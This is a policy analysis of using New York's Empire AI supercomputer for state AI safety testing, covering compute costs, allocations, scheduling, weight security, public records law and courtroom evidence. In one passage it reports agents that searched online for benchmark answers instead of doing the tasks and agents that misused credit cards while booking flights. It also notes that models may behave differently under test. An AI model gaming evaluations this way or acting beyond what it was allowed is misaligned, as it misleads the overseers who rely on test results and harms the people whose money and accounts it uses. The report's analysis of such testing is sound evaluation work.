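Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, measures computing in H100-equivalents, each matching the peak performance of one H100 GPU. A B200 counts as about two and a half, so Beta has roughly 720 and Alpha nearly 200. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, when the total was 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents. That averages more than a million per company, over 1,000 times what Empire AI has. Epoch's estimates rest partly on assumptions about how quickly companies install new chips, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

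The gap has surely grown since then. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), also from Epoch AI, lists first a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its capacity is about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

Most tests don't require anything like this, because testers aren't training a new model or serving customers. The gap matters more when the danger depends on heavy computing. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand copies of itself or other models. A state might reasonably want to know what an open-weight model could do when run this way. A thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second for three days produce 13 billion tokens in a single attempt, more than the whole example test. Agents working that fast also use GPUs inefficiently.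 Based on SemiAnalysis's rough estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at this speed, ten attempts would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of Beta's GPU-hours for a year.

### Is computing the scarce resource?

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* makes the best case that computing now limits AI testing. According to the article, academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money for testing frontier agents before they run into technical limits. Reliable results require repeated runs, since an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time on one attempt may succeed on all eight attempts only 25 percent of the time. Repeating a 21,730-run study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Testers can shrink a set of simple questions a hundredfold and still rank models correctly, but they can shrink agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The worry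 is that only developers will be able to afford good tests of their products.

Universities are also falling further behind industry. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* found that university computing grows by about 18 percent a year, compared with about 78 percent in industry.

Many of the article's figures are API fees, which weakens this argument for New York. The fees show that money is scarce, but more GPUs in Buffalo would not reduce them. The argument is stronger for tests that involve training, large groups of agents or week-long tasks, which a university with a few dozen GPUs could not run. Empire AI makes some of these tests possible in New York for the first time.

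For the example test, however, people would cost much more than GPUs. If an expert needs four hours to write and check each task, 1,000 tasks take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. At $300,000 a year per evaluator, the middle estimate given earlier, this work would cost $600,000, nearly a hundred times the $6,200 for computing. Testers could reuse the tasks on later models, but they would have to keep replacing tasks that had leaked or become too easy.

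If a test's tasks are poor, the computing used to run it is wasted. The Hugging Face article mentions a customer service benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. Someone also has to check what the agents did during the runs. When Kapoor and Stroebl had a language model help inspect their logs, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that had misused credit cards while booking flights. Language models can do more of this checking every month, and they can also write tasks, which will bring the $600,000 down. That figure would have to fall a long way before GPUs became the larger expense.

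Access to closed models is even scarcer. McFadyen and colleagues included Claude Mythos Preview in their cybersecurity results because Anthropic had given AISI a version to test. Anthropic restricts how ordinary customers can use its current models. Fable 5.2's safeguards block many cybersecurity and biology questions or pass them to weaker models, unless the customer has qualified for a verification program. Without that approval, the Center could spend much of its $500,000 on answers from those weaker models.

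So the supply of computing limits a few ambitious kinds of research, but probably not the testing that Hochul promised. If the Center had another million dollars for testing closed models, it would do better to spend the money on evaluators and API fees than on more GPUs.

### Aging before Gamma opens

Beta will be between a year and a half and two years old when Gamma opens, if it opens in 2028 as planned. Faster chips are already appearing. In Nvidia's preview results with DeepSeek R1, its next generation, Vera Rubin, generated about 2.3 times as many tokens per GPU as the type Beta uses, and 2.7 times as many when replies had to be fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest center's capacity would grow about elevenfold in Beta's first two years.

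Beta should get faster during that time as programmers find better ways to use the same chips. LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports that changes to its software, including lower numerical precision, raised output on Beta's type of GPU by up to eight times in less than four months. Gains that large usually come early in a chip's life, so Empire AI shouldn't count on many more of them. Empire AI would also need staff to keep installing and adjusting the software.

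New software won't add memory to a rack, though compression can fit a larger model into the same memory. A Beta rack has about 13,400 gigabytes. A model with 20 trillion weights, seven times the size of Kimi K3, would fit at half a byte per weight and leave about a quarter of the memory for conversations. The largest open-weight models will therefore probably still fit in 2028, but each rack may be able to run only a few attempts at a time.

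Longer tasks are likely to be the bigger strain. If the number of tokens testers need to see what the newest models can do grows tenfold each year, a test that now takes 0.11 percent of Beta's annual computing capacity will take 11 percent by the end of 2028, not counting any savings from better software.

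## Getting time on Empire AI

Neither Empire AI nor Binghamton has announced a reserved share of the machines for the Center. The Center's researchers have to apply for time through their own universities, usually once a year, and the consortium has announced no fast track for urgent safety tests. The amount of time they need is a smaller problem, since the example test of an open-weight model, at about 2,800 GPU-hours on Beta, would use less than one percent of what a single member institution gets each year.

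### From proposal to first job

Empire AI's terms and conditions require a project's principal investigator, the researcher responsible for it, to be on the faculty or staff of a member institution and to live in the United States. Everyone else on the project must also live in the United States and have an email address from a member institution. The executive director can approve exceptions.

Some campuses are stricter about who can apply. Columbia University accepts proposals only from people with full-time appointments that qualify them to lead research. UAlbany also lets postdocs and students request access, according to its *Empire AI Access Request*. The Center's 80 or so researchers will work from their home institutions, so the rules they face will depend on their campus.

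Most projects get their time through an annual call for proposals. In 2025, the University of Rochester took proposals from August 1 to September 17 for allocations due to start in December. An internal committee reviewed the proposals. Applicants had to describe the possible scientific results, and the university gave priority to projects with outside funding or a plan to get it. Proposals to run routine safety tests would probably do badly on these criteria because such tests produce little new science. A proposal to develop a better test would be much more likely to succeed, and the researchers could then use the test on several models in the same project.

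Projects that pass the campus review go to Empire AI. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of a 2025 paper by Empire AI's leaders, lists a central review and then a check for export control and compliance. Export-control law restricts the transfer of some technology and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals. A project on cyberattacks or biological weapons might therefore get more questions than one on weather forecasting.

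Once a project has its allocation, the researchers still have to set up accounts and software. The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* advises them to try their software on the campus's own computers first, including some with ARM processors like Beta's. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *FAQ* says that researchers there must attend an introductory session before they get an account.

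One month after the allocation ends, the principal investigator must submit a one-page report for non-experts and a single slide to Empire AI. Empire AI's *Project reports and highlights* (2025) makes both a condition of getting more time.

### What a test costs in service units

Empire AI counts use of its machines in service units, which let it charge for different chips and for storage on one scale. Empire AI's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (2025) sets these rates:

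| Resource | Service units |
|---|---|
| One GPU on Alpha for an hour | 1 |
| One GPU on Beta for an hour | 2 |
| One general-purpose processor node for an hour | 0.5 |
| One terabyte of storage for a month, up to 100 terabytes | 8.333 |
| Priority queue | Double the usual rate |
| Shared resources | Half the usual rate |

The example test therefore uses 2,800 × 2, or 5,600, service units. Each institutional allocation is 700,000 units a year, so the test would use 0.8 percent of a year's allocation. In the priority queue, it would require 11,200 units, or 1.6 percent.

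Beta is good value for this kind of work. Going by the official speed figures, each of its GPUs does about 14 times as much inference as one of Alpha's, for twice the charge. Storage can use more units than the test itself, since keeping 100 terabytes of records for a year takes 10,000 units. Storage beyond 100 terabytes is free, but Empire AI schedules it separately and for a fixed period.

The next table applies the Beta rate to some of the larger jobs estimated earlier.

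| Job on Beta | GPU-hours | Service units | Share of one institution's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test, 10 billion tokens | 2,800 | 5,600 | 0.8% |
| Train two 8-billion-weight models | 5,300 | 10,600 | 1.5% |
| Example test at the slowest measured speed | 18,800 | 37,600 | 5.4% |
| 100 week-long tasks, ten attempts each | 31,000 | 62,000 | 8.9% |
| Ten three-day attempts by a thousand agents | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 143% |

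Empire AI expects each institution to support about 35 projects, which works out to an average of 20,000 units a year per project, enough to run the example test three times. At Columbia, researchers can request only 2,000 units at first for a new project, enough for about a third of the test, and have to request the rest separately. Columbia prices a unit at 50 cents and pays half of that, so the full test would cost its researchers $1,400.

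### Nine shares for ten members

Alpha and Beta together provide about 6.3 million service units a year. That equals nine institutional allocations of 700,000 units each, although Empire AI has ten members.

The Flatiron Institute appears to be the member without an allocation. The University of Rochester's invitation limited the 2025 call to nine named academic institutions, and Flatiron was not one of them. A $6 million grant program for Empire AI projects lists the same nine. Flatiron's employees can join those projects only as unfunded collaborators, according to the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026). The consortium had seven members in its first year, and Empire AI's *Slurm Partitions (Queues)* listed a separate queue on Alpha for each of them except Flatiron.

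Flatiron's staff may still be able to use the machines, since Empire AI's current scheduling rules for Alpha refer to ten institutions. Empire AI doesn't seem to have explained the difference publicly.

The nine allocations add up to the full 6.3 million units, so any share for the Center would have to come out of an existing one. The most likely source is SUNY, which gets a single allocation for Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook. If the four campuses split it evenly, Binghamton would have 175,000 units, and the example test would use 3.2 percent of them. In practice, SUNY assigns units to individual projects based on their proposals.

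There may be a little spare capacity. All 480 GPUs running nonstop for a year would provide about 6.7 million units, and Empire AI published the 6.3 million figure in August 2025, before it finished upgrading Alpha. But repairs and idle time will take up some of the difference.

### Whose job runs first

An allocation entitles a project to a certain amount of computing but doesn't reserve particular hours. Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides which job starts next and on which GPUs.

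Empire AI first gave universities priority in weekly turns. Starting in December 2024, one of six universities had first claim each week on part of Alpha, initially 12 of its 13 servers and later six. If a job from that week's university needed a server that someone else was using, the scheduler stopped the other job within minutes and put it back in the queue. Empire AI's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption* gave September 1, 2025 as the end date for this rotation.

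Alpha now uses "fair share" scheduling, which favors whoever has used the machine least. Under Empire AI's rules from March 2026, the scheduler scores every waiting job once an hour. It weights low recent use at 50,000, waiting time at 10,000 and job size at 5,000. A job from a group that has hardly used Alpha can therefore start ahead of one that has waited for days. No institution can use more than 96 of Alpha's 192 GPUs at once, and no researcher can run more than 30 jobs at a time.

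This should suit testers who need the machine only a few times a year. However, the scheduler also bases priority on each institution's overall share, so heavy use by researchers at Buffalo and Stony Brook could lower a Binghamton job's priority. The Center could reduce that risk by having approved projects at two or three member institutions and submitting the test wherever the wait was shortest.

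Beta has its own scheduler, and each job must use at least four GPUs. Jobs that need many servers close together may wait longer, according to Empire AI's *GB200 NVL72 SuperPOD*. Testers can often avoid that wait, because a compressed model with a trillion weights fits on four GPUs. They could run up to 18 separate copies of the model instead of requesting a whole rack, and each copy could start as soon as four GPUs were free.

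The University at Buffalo also warns that Empire AI may automatically cancel jobs that leave their GPUs idle. A test of agents could easily do this, because the model has nothing to compute while an agent waits for a program to finish or a simulated website to load. Testers would need to run enough agents on each copy of the model to keep its GPUs busy.

### When the units run out

Empire AI began enforcing allocations on October 1, 2026. It does not bill a project that uses up its units, but the project can then run jobs only in a free queue, where the scheduler can stop them to make room for others.

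Interruptions disrupt an evaluation less than most work because it consists of thousands of separate attempts. If the software saves each result as it comes in, an interruption loses only the attempts in progress. Those losses could still be large, since a million-token attempt can take 18 hours at the most efficient setting. The interruptible queue would be reasonable for repeat tests with no deadline, but a poor choice for a test that a regulator needed within days.

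Access to the free queue lasts three months. If the project has no new allocation after the first month, Empire AI asks its users to cut their files to the 100 gigabytes that everyone gets free. A month later, it gives them one more month to remove the rest before it deletes their accounts. It keeps no backups, so the testers would need to copy their results elsewhere well before then.

### An urgent test after an incident

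Governor Hochul's office reported in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) that more than 300 projects were "already queued up to use the system" when Beta opened. Projects share the machine and run jobs whenever they need to, so a new test would not have to wait for the others to finish. Empire AI had planned for a similar number, with 35 projects at each of nine institutions, or 315 in total. At 20,000 units each, 300 projects would use 6 million of the 6.3 million units.

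The machines are therefore nearly full on paper and could well be full in practice. Alpha was running at maximum capacity within a year of its launch, with only 85 projects, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*. The University at Buffalo told unsuccessful applicants that there had been many more proposals than the system could support.

Suppose that in March 2027, criminals use an open-weight model to break into a hospital's network, and DIGIT asks the Center whether the model could be used against other hospitals. If the Center already has a suitable project with enough units left, its testers could download the model and submit the job that day. They would wait for GPUs, perhaps for hours, perhaps for several days, and the test would then take 39 hours on the equivalent of one rack. Using the priority queue, at double the usual rate, should shorten the wait, but by how much would depend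 on how many others were using it.

Without an approved project, applying for time would take far longer than running the test. SUNY's current round of allocations runs until June 2027, and Rochester's 2025 call set the planned start more than ten weeks after the proposal deadline. Buffalo's faculty can ask for time outside the annual cycle. The university's research office reviews the request and passes it to Empire AI, which decides based on availability. Buffalo doesn't promise an answer by a particular date.

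The Center should therefore apply for a standing project before anything goes wrong. The project description would have to be broad, because Empire AI lets researchers use the machines only for the activities it approved. A description such as "evaluating the safeguards and dangerous capabilities of large language models" would cover models not yet released when the Center applied, which a project to test one named model would not.

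### The terms from a regulator's side

A DIGIT employee, an investigator from the attorney general's office, or a private evaluator on a state contract can't log in under the ordinary rules, because none of them works for a member institution. The executive director could make an exception for them. A member university could also formally appoint an outside tester, since Empire AI accepts members' appointees as well as their employees. The appointment would have to be genuine, because Buffalo doesn't allow external collaborators on the machines. People without accounts can still write the test questions and read the results, which may be all a regulator needs.

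Empire AI publishes the principal investigator's name, institution and department, along with the project's title, abstract and statement of its wider benefits. It also publishes the final slide and report, which must summarize the major findings. A standing project with a general title would reveal little about which company's model the Center was testing, but a confidential test would still be hard to reconcile with the duty to report findings.

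The data belong to the principal investigator and the project, subject to the policies of the university and the project's funders. Empire AI claims no rights over them. The terms don't entitle the state to the results just because it helps pay for the machines, so DIGIT would need an agreement with the researchers' university to get the full records of a test.

The limits on data are the most serious obstacle. Empire AI accepts only non-confidential data, and its systems don't meet the federal standard for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but unclassified government material. Columbia also bars its researchers from using personal and health information that would identify someone. An open-weight model isn't confidential, but the Center couldn't load an unreleased model a company had supplied in confidence, the risk summaries that developers send to DIGIT, or real conversations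 between a chatbot and suicidal users. Columbia expects part of Beta to be ready for sensitive data by late 2026 or early 2027, but that plan mainly concerns medical records, and a developer might want stronger protection for its weights.

The terms neither forbid nor expressly allow enforcement work or work under contract. Research for an outside sponsor must be acceptable, because the terms refer to funding agencies and Columbia gives its researchers wording to use in grant budgets. If DIGIT paid for a study of chatbot safeguards and the professors were free to publish it, the study would look much like any other sponsored research. A test that the attorney general ordered to build a case against one company would fit less easily, because the terms were written for researchers and the consortium's stated mission is academic.

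Empire AI also has no stated policy on tests that produce dangerous material. An evaluation might have a model write working attack code thousands of times, and a security team that didn't know about the project could reasonably mistake this for misuse. Empire AI can suspend users without notice for breaking its terms, and can report them to law enforcement. The Center should get written approval before running such tests, and could ask about enforcement work in the same letter. Empire AI can change its terms at any time without notice, so it could settle both points quickly if its board agreed.

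### Ways to get time sooner

Renting computers would be the quickest solution. In early 2026, GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, advertised B200s from $4 an hour each, or from $8 in the kind of rack that Beta uses. At those prices, the example test would cost between $11,200 and $22,400. Ten such tests a year in the more expensive racks would cost $224,000, less than the middle estimate of $300,000 for one evaluator. Renting would be expensive only for the largest experiments, such as the one with a thousand agents, which would cost about $4 million at $8 an hour. These are starting prices, so actual costs may be higher, and GMI Cloud listed its cheaper B200s as having limited availability.

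A reserved share on Empire AI would make sense if it were small. Two percent of the total, or 126,000 service units, would be enough for 22 example tests a year and would displace about six average projects across the consortium. Making the Center a tenth equal partner would give it 630,000 units, enough for 112 such tests, which is far more than a team of ten to fifteen people could design and check. It would also take 70,000 units, or three and a half average projects, from each of the nine institutions.

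Reserving hardware would waste more. A rack set aside all year would take up 1.26 million units, a fifth of what Empire AI can allocate, and testers wouldn't be using it most of the time. Other researchers could use it through the interruptible queue but couldn't rely on it for long jobs.

An emergency queue would solve the timing problem with much less lost computing time. Empire AI has already run a scheduler that cleared servers within minutes, and it tells Beta's users to save their progress regularly. If the interrupted jobs on one rack had saved their work every four hours, they would lose two hours each on average, or 144 GPU-hours in total. Their owners would also wait an extra day or two. This would anger researchers with a conference deadline, so Empire AI would need a strict rule about what counts as an emergency. It could, for example, require a written request from DIGIT and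 allow no more than four a year.

The state could also ask Empire AI to admit DIGIT as a member. DIGIT's staff could then apply for time without going through a university, but membership might be expensive. The three institutions that joined in 2025 brought $50 million, an average of almost $17 million each. DIGIT would also need technical staff to use the machine. Some professors might object to sharing a research consortium with a regulator, especially those whose work AI companies help to fund. An agreement with Binghamton would give DIGIT most of the same benefits for far less money.

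The best arrangement for the next two years would be a standing project with a small reserved share, emergency access a few times a year and some money to rent computing time. Most of this needs the consent of members, who would each give up a little of their own time on the machine. Reserving a share would be easier on Gamma, the new machine, because Empire AI could set aside part of it for safety tests before anyone has an allocation.

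## Keeping tests secure, independent and usable as evidence

Empire AI's shared machines are secure enough for testing open-weight models but not for holding a company's unreleased weights. New York's public records law would probably let the public see most of the numbers from the Center's own tests. The Center doesn't appear to have published any rules on conflicts of interest. A carefully recorded test could still help the attorney general, mainly by showing that a specific published claim is wrong.

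### Security on a shared machine

Beta's roughly 300 projects have many users, and a thief could get onto the machine with just one user's login. In May 2020, intruders used stolen university logins to enter supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and several centers shut their machines down for days. Some of those intruders apparently wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and an unreleased frontier model would attract more capable thieves.

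Empire AI's terms forbid users from sharing accounts, having more than one, or logging in from restricted countries. The consortium says it follows national good practice for securing research supercomputers. These protections are reasonable for most science, but the terms also limit the machines to non-confidential data. Caltech similarly warns its researchers that a shared cluster may be unsuitable for health records, sensitive government information or export-controlled material.

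RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the best-known guide to protecting weights. It describes 38 ways to steal them and five levels of security. The lowest level would stop amateurs, and the highest might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. The guide advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, watch for disloyal insiders and hire outsiders to try to steal them.

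Most of that advice suits an academic cluster poorly, because the cluster is meant to give many people access and let them move large files. A compressed model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in about seven minutes. Researchers routinely copy datasets of that size, so the transfer might not stand out. The victims might not learn of the theft until the model appeared for download, perhaps months later.

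Tests of open-weight models can also produce material that needs protection, such as working attack code for an unfixed flaw. The test questions need protection too, because a developer that obtained them could train its next model on them. Testers can detect this by holding back some questions of equal difficulty. A model that does much better on the used questions than on those held back was probably trained on the used ones.

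Empire AI's limit on confidential data appears to rule out using its shared machines for confidential questions about weapons, so the Center would need other hardware for the most sensitive part of a test.

### What separate hardware would change

Universities often set up a secure enclave, a separate group of computers with its own logins, network and rules. Florida International University's *FIU CUI Acceptable Use Policy* describes one for sensitive government information. Only authorized users can use it, and only for work that involves such information. The enclave follows a federal standard. The version of that standard for defense contractors has 110 requirements, on subjects such as encryption, login checks and activity records.

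The Center could build something similar on a small scale. One server with eight H200 GPUs would hold the compressed trillion-weight model and probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, which the Center could pay from its capital money if that arrives. The server would be adequate for confidential questions and dangerous outputs. A developer might still refuse to put unreleased weights on it, because the federal standard was written for sensitive documents, not files that foreign intelligence services would make a special effort to steal.

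Chip makers use "secure enclave" to mean a protection built into the processor, which encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. Before the data's owner releases the key, the owner's software checks a cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine and running the agreed program. Microsoft describes a medical version by the company BeeKeeperAI, which runs a developer's encrypted algorithm on a hospital's encrypted records inside the enclave, without either side seeing the other's material.

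New York could use the same arrangement to test an unreleased model. The developer would send encrypted weights and the Center would send encrypted questions. The Center would never hold a readable copy of the model, and the developer couldn't train on the questions. But the testers could run only programs that both sides had approved, which would make it hard to follow up an unexpected result by examining the model's activations.

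Microsoft sells this kind of service but says little about the weaknesses on its page. In 2025, academic researchers broke the protection on several makers' chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the server. Nvidia has marketed Vera Rubin, the generation after Beta's, as its first system to extend the protection across a whole rack. If Empire AI wants to offer such tests on large models, Gamma will suit them better than Beta.

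### What the public can ask to see

New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) opens state agencies' records to the public unless an exemption applies. It covers DIGIT, as part of the Department of Financial Services, and Binghamton.

Empire AI's position under FOIL is less certain. Empire AI is a nonprofit corporation, according to *Loeb Guides Consortium in Formation and Launch of Empire AI* (2024) from Loeb & Loeb, the law firm that helped set it up, and FOIL doesn't usually cover nonprofits. In 1994, however, New York's highest court applied the law to a nonprofit development corporation in Buffalo, partly because the city controlled it. The state has less control over Empire AI than Buffalo had over that corporation. Empire AI's *Governance* lists directors from SUNY and CUNY alongside several from private universities, and the state's technology division only sends an observer. But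 the state owns the facility and has paid for most of it, so a court could rule either way.

This may not matter much for test results, because FOIL also covers records that someone else holds for an agency. In 1995, the same court ruled that a textbook list held by a SUNY campus's private services company was a SUNY record, though SUNY could withhold it to protect the bookseller from competitors. Logs that a Binghamton professor keeps on Beta would probably likewise count as Binghamton's records.

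PEER's *New York Public Record Laws*, a summary by an environmental whistleblower group, lists two exemptions that would come up often. Agencies can withhold trade secrets and company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. They can also withhold internal and interagency material, but not the statistics and facts in it. If Binghamton sent DIGIT a memo about a test, DIGIT could probably keep the professors' opinions private but would have to release the number of forbidden answers.

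Other exemptions cover records that could endanger someone's life or interfere with a law enforcement investigation. Another covers examination questions until the examiners have used them for the last time. Lawmakers presumably had human candidates in mind, but a lawyer could try to argue that the exemption also covers AI tests.

The RAISE Act adds exemptions for what companies tell the state. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents, their assessments of risk from internal use, and any report that DIGIT passes to another governmental entity. It has no exemption for the state's own test results.

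The same section could prevent the Center's two interim directors from reading reports on internal use that DIGIT sends to the Center. DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit these reports to "only personnel authorized to know the information", and the section expressly lets it pass them to governmental entities. Binghamton probably qualifies as one, but the directors work at Columbia, which doesn't, and Cornell Tech, which very likely doesn't either. A contract that made named researchers DIGIT's consultants would probably solve this.

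Companies and agencies can interpret the trade secret exemption very broadly. In *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (Justia), the petitioner had asked the state prison agency for records on COMPAS, a commercial program that scores prisoners' risks and needs. The request covered the scoring formulas, comparison data and all studies of whether the program worked in New York. In June 2022, the agency refused all of it, partly to protect the vendor's trade secrets, and the petitioner had to appeal and then go to court. A developer could make the same trade secret argument about a test of its model that used confidential information.

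Courts don't automatically accept claims that records are exempt from FOIL. A 2025 decision published by the New York State Courts repeats the rule that blanket exemptions conflict with FOIL's purpose, and that a judge who can't tell whether an exemption covers a whole record should inspect it privately. The Center should therefore mark confidential passages as it writes each record. Requests can arrive quickly. In a case on FindLaw, companies gave the state's utility regulator an unredacted account of where their lead-covered cables were, and a reporter requested it four days later.

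### Publishing during an investigation

Outside scientists need to read about a test to check it, but a developer that has supplied confidential information will want to see the paper first. Universities commonly give a sponsor 30 to 60 days to point out its own secrets, but no right to block the findings. Federal export rules exempt most research that a university intends to publish, and a project could lose that exemption if it gave a sponsor that right.

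The attorney general might also ask for a delay, because a company that learns of a damaging test can change the model before investigators have recorded how it behaved. But if the Center finds an easy way to get weapon instructions from a model, it should tell the developer at once, even if that weakens a future case. Complete logs would still preserve most of the evidence.

An agreement between DIGIT and the Center could limit how long publication can be delayed, perhaps to 90 days, and require the Center to list every result it is holding back and the date it will publish each one. Without a limit, an investigation could become an excuse to suppress a result. Signs of this would include a growing list of overdue papers, or long delays for one company but not its competitors.

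If the attorney general needed more work after that, the office could hire an expert to repeat the test, which would keep legal strategy out of the professors' research. The professors could still be drawn into the case, since the developer could subpoena their notes to look for mistakes.

### Who could influence the testers

Tom Secunda chairs the board that controls the supercomputer and led the gift that pays for the Center. A director who wants another gift or more time on the machine has a reason to avoid upsetting him. Still, the danger seems modest, because Bloomberg LP sells AI tools to financial firms but isn't a frontier developer, so few tests of frontier models would directly affect its business. SUNY also calls Secunda the board's "independent Chair", and nothing in the public descriptions of the gift gives donors a say over which models the Center tests.

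Not knowing who the other donors are is a bigger problem. SUNY's announcement credits "a group of donors" led by Secunda but doesn't name the rest, while Binghamton University attributes the whole $30 million to Secunda. If one of the unnamed donors owned a large stake in an AI developer, readers of the Center's results wouldn't know.

The two organizations also share people. A February 2025 summary (Empire AI, 2025) lists Jeannette Wing, now the Center's interim co-director, as Columbia's board member, together with Elizabeth Fine, Hochul's former counsel. If Wing is still on the board when the Center asks for a reserved share of the machine, she should leave that decision to the other directors.

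Empire AI's member universities have their own ties to AI companies. In November 2025, the AI Alliance, an industry and academic group, ran ads against the RAISE Act, warning that it would "stifle job growth", according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Two of the universities, Cornell and New York University, belong to the alliance. The Verge described their involvement in the campaign as inadvertent, and membership doesn't mean that a university's professors oppose the law. But the article reports that OpenAI and its competitors have increasingly courted universities as research partners. Binghamton also expects the Center to work with industry.

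The Center could bar researchers from testing models from a company that funds their laboratory, employs them as consultants or in which they invest. This would work better than banning industry money altogether, which would exclude many of the people who know most about these models. With more than 80 researchers, the Center should usually be able to find someone without a conflict, though this would be harder in a specialty with only two or three experts.

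Hochul's influence may be the hardest to limit. The governor appoints most of SUNY's trustees and the superintendent who oversees DIGIT, and has promoted the Center as proof that New York leads the country on AI safety. A harsh result would support the governor's criticism of AI companies, while a mild one might help attract their investment.

New York has one strong protection against this. Voters elect the attorney general separately, so the governor can't decide whether the state sues. The developers' payments to DIGIT are also less of a problem because a large developer can't threaten to withhold the money after a bad result. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it must pay its share to operate a frontier model in the state.

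The table compares the usual safeguards with what New York appears to have so far.

| Safeguard | What exists | What the Center should add |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Universities' rules on researchers' outside income | Names of all donors, and each tester's industry funding |
| Recusal | General ethics rules at each institution | A rule on who can't test which company |
| Publication rights | Academic freedom, and Empire AI's publication of project reports | A written right to publish tests done for DIGIT |
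| Outside review | Peer review, usually months after the test | A repeat by a second team before the state relies on a result |

The Center should also publish its testing schedule in advance. If it announced that it would test every large developer's main model each spring, people would notice when one was missing.

### What the attorney general needs from a finding

At the November launch, Secunda said the Center could "give public officials evidence they can use", according to the Politico report quoted on Slashdot. How strong the evidence must be depends on how officials use it. A plausible result with clear notes may be enough to justify asking a company for documents. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had more likely than not broken the law, and the company's experts would look for mistakes in every step.

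New York courts generally admit evidence from a new scientific method only if scientists in the field have accepted it. This is a problem for the Center, whose researchers mostly want to invent new methods. A test that other laboratories have used for years would be much easier to defend in court, though less interesting to publish.

In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 estate case, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check financial calculations but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge had a similar question entered into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The court gave Copilot's calculations no weight and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it. Testers would present a model's answers as test results rather than as a source of facts, but a judge would still want to know exactly what they had asked.

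A finding that the attorney general could use in court would need:

- The exact model version. For an open-weight model, testers can record a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. For a closed model, they need the developer's version name and the time of each request.
- Every setting, including the standing instructions, filters, tools, token limit and degree of randomness.
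- A plan written before the test, with the questions, number of runs and grading rule. If testers check 20 true claims and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one.
- Repeated runs with an error range, and at least two graders who don't know which company's model they are grading.
- Complete logs, including crashed and discarded runs, with a copy outside Empire AI, since the consortium keeps no backups.
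- An expert who understands the whole test and can spend several days preparing and testifying. A graduate student who ran it may have left the state by then.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer states in its transparency report that its model refuses at least 99 percent of requests for help making a biological weapon. Testers at the Center send the public version 400 such requests, and it gives a forbidden answer to 12 of them.

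The failure rate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3 percent. Another 400 trials would probably give a slightly different number, so the testers calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of tests. The Wilson formula, which works well for low rates, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.03, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 1.7 to 5.2 percent. The developer's claim allows a failure rate of at most 1 percent, which is below that range. If the true rate were 1 percent, the testers would expect four forbidden answers, and fewer than one in 1,000 such tests would produce 12 or more.

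| If the developer had claimed that the model | The 12 answers would show |
|---|---|
| Never gives a forbidden answer | The claim is false, after even one confirmed answer |
| Refuses at least 99% of requests | The claim is very probably false for requests like these |
| Refuses at least 98% of requests | Little, since a true failure rate of 2% would give 12 or more about 11% of the time |
| Refuses at least 95% of requests | No conflict with the claim |
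| Has safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low | Something relevant, but no answer |

The calculation treats the 400 trials as independent, but they may not be. Suppose the testers wrote only 40 requests and sent each one ten times. If one request produced seven of the forbidden answers and another produced five, the testers found two weak spots, and the interval would widen to roughly zero to 7 percent, which would no longer contradict the 99 percent claim. Testers would do better to write 400 different requests, or to report how the failures were spread across requests.

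The developer could also object to the grading. New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) doesn't count information as a catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in much the same form. A biologist might conclude that eight of the 12 answers only repeated a textbook. The remaining four would give a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, which matches the developer's claim. A larger test wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what counts as a forbidden answer.

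Even a low failure rate can be dangerous. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer has an independent 3 percent chance of success, someone who tries 30 times has a 60 percent chance of getting at least one. The test doesn't measure whether that answer would help the person build a weapon. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

The test is even weaker evidence of whether the developer followed its published safety framework. New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to cover the decision to release a model. Suppose the developer commits in its framework not to release a model until it refuses 99 percent of requests in the developer's own test. The developer may have run that test honestly, got 99.4 percent and released the model. The Center may then have found a lower refusal rate because its requests were harder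 or because a later update weakened the safeguards.

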